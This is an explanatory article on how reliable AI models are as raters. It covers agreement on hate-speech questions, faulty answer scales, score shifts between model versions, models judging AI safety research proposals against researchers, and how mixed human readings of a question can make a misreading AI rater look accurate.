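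The models largely shared their reading of "hate speech". Their agreement with one another on that question was the second highest of the ten questions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.861), but their average agreement with the median human answer was the lowest (weighted kappa of 0.700). A developer who looked only at agreement between models would have considered this one of the best questions.

Question order also mattered. When the researchers reversed it, most models became less likely to give hateful ratings. The change was statistically significant for the four models that scored lowest on a general measure of capability. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by nearly half. The researchers did not reverse the order for people, so the result doesn't show that people are less affected by question order.

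The models' severity also depended on whom a comment was about. All nine rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than the human scale predicted, and they generally did so less readily than predicted for comments about gay people. Since the scale comes from human ratings, these gaps could reflect bias in the models, the human raters or both.

### High agreement on a faulty scale

Most of the questions had five possible answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Moving up to each next answer should require a more hateful comment than the step before. But when the models answered the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, some higher steps required a less hateful comment than the step before. As a result, at least one answer was never the most likely choice, however mild or hateful the comment, so the five answers did not represent five distinct degrees.

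| Question | Alpha among nine models | Alpha among people |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizes the group | 0.723 | 0.553 |
| Calls for violence | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| Calls for genocide | 0.547 | 0.640 |

The models still agreed better than people did on the first two questions, and well enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. But alpha will be high if all nine models jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same comments, even though the answers in between are useless. Only the genocide question had agreement low enough to raise suspicion.

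The questions are probably partly at fault. Because of the human ratings, the dataset's makers had already reduced all three questions to two answers each, not only the one about genocide.

Like Ruth, a model can give the same answer every time while misreading the question, so asking it again is no better a test of its reading than it is of a person's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older models each scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97% of responses, and the other for 92%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine people's scores.

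### A new version is a new rater

AI raters also change when a company updates its model. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a model by correlation would not have seen the difference in severity.

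On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while 11 models were spread over 15% to 33% of it. A larger group normally has a wider range, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

The audit included five changes from an older model to a newer one.

| Change | Shift in average score |
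|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so a developer can't predict the direction of the next shift from the last one. Developers also can't always keep using the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

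A developer should therefore treat a new version of an AI rater as a new rater, and have it score some items the old version has also scored before mixing their ratings. In Sunkavalli's tests, scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift took about 100 essays. With 100 human-scored essays to calibrate each version, the false drop of 133 points between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 shrank to nearly zero on average.

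Calibration helped much less with individual essays. Correcting each model's average severity reduced the typical gap between its scores and the human scores from 191 points to 160. The remaining gap comes from disagreement about particular essays. Some of it may be error in the human scores, which came from essay-correction websites with no record of who had rated what. Such errors don't affect the spread between models or the shifts between versions.

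All the models ran on one hosting platform, so a change in how the platform ran them could explain part of a shift in scores. The audit used scores rather than choices between responses. An update that made a model equally harsher or more lenient toward two responses would change their scores but not which one scored higher, so the audit doesn't show how many preference labels an update would reverse.

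### Judging research proposals

AI raters compare less well with people on a task where quality is hard to verify. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

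Researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before discussion. Afterwards they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, despite doing very well on other kinds of tasks. Even so, Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

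The human figure is also an estimate. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from researchers in the other discussion pair, so different people may have judged the two proposals. Agreement was 83% when they counted only pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, but this covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

Some of the gap may arise because models read the task differently from people. Baig and colleagues found signs that when two proposals addressed the same research question, models gave too much weight to how well each answered it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Time may matter too. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

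### When the human standard mixes several readings

Baig and colleagues use human judgment as the standard because a program can't check whether a research proposal is promising. A program also can't check whether a response is helpful, because that depends on what people need. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for human judgment, since models often learn from similar text and preference data and can misread a question in the same way.

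But human labels may combine several readings. Suppose a developer uses "helpful" to mean easy to act on, but 60% of the human raters take it to mean informative and only 40% read it as intended. Suppose also that everyone applies their reading without mistakes, and consider only pairs where the two readings favor different responses.

| Who is compared with the human raters | Matches a random person | Matches the majority |
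|---|---|---|
| AI rater that looks for information | 60% | 100% |
| AI rater that looks for ease of use | 40% | 0% |
| Another random person | 52% | 60% |

The AI rater that misreads the question gets the best results, and the one that does what the developer wanted gets the worst. An AI rater can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another and still judge the wrong thing. In *TaP*, a student and a model agreed on 83% of pairs on average, while two students agreed on 78%. These figures could mean either that the models avoided the students' individual mistakes or that they followed the most common reading.

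To find out which reading an AI rater applies, a developer needs pairs on which the readings conflict, labeled by people who know the intended reading. Models also make the human data easier to examine. A developer could have an AI rater judge every pair twice, once for which response is more informative and once for which is easier to act on, then see which set of answers each person's labels match more often. People should first check a sample of both sets, because the model may misread the narrower questions too.
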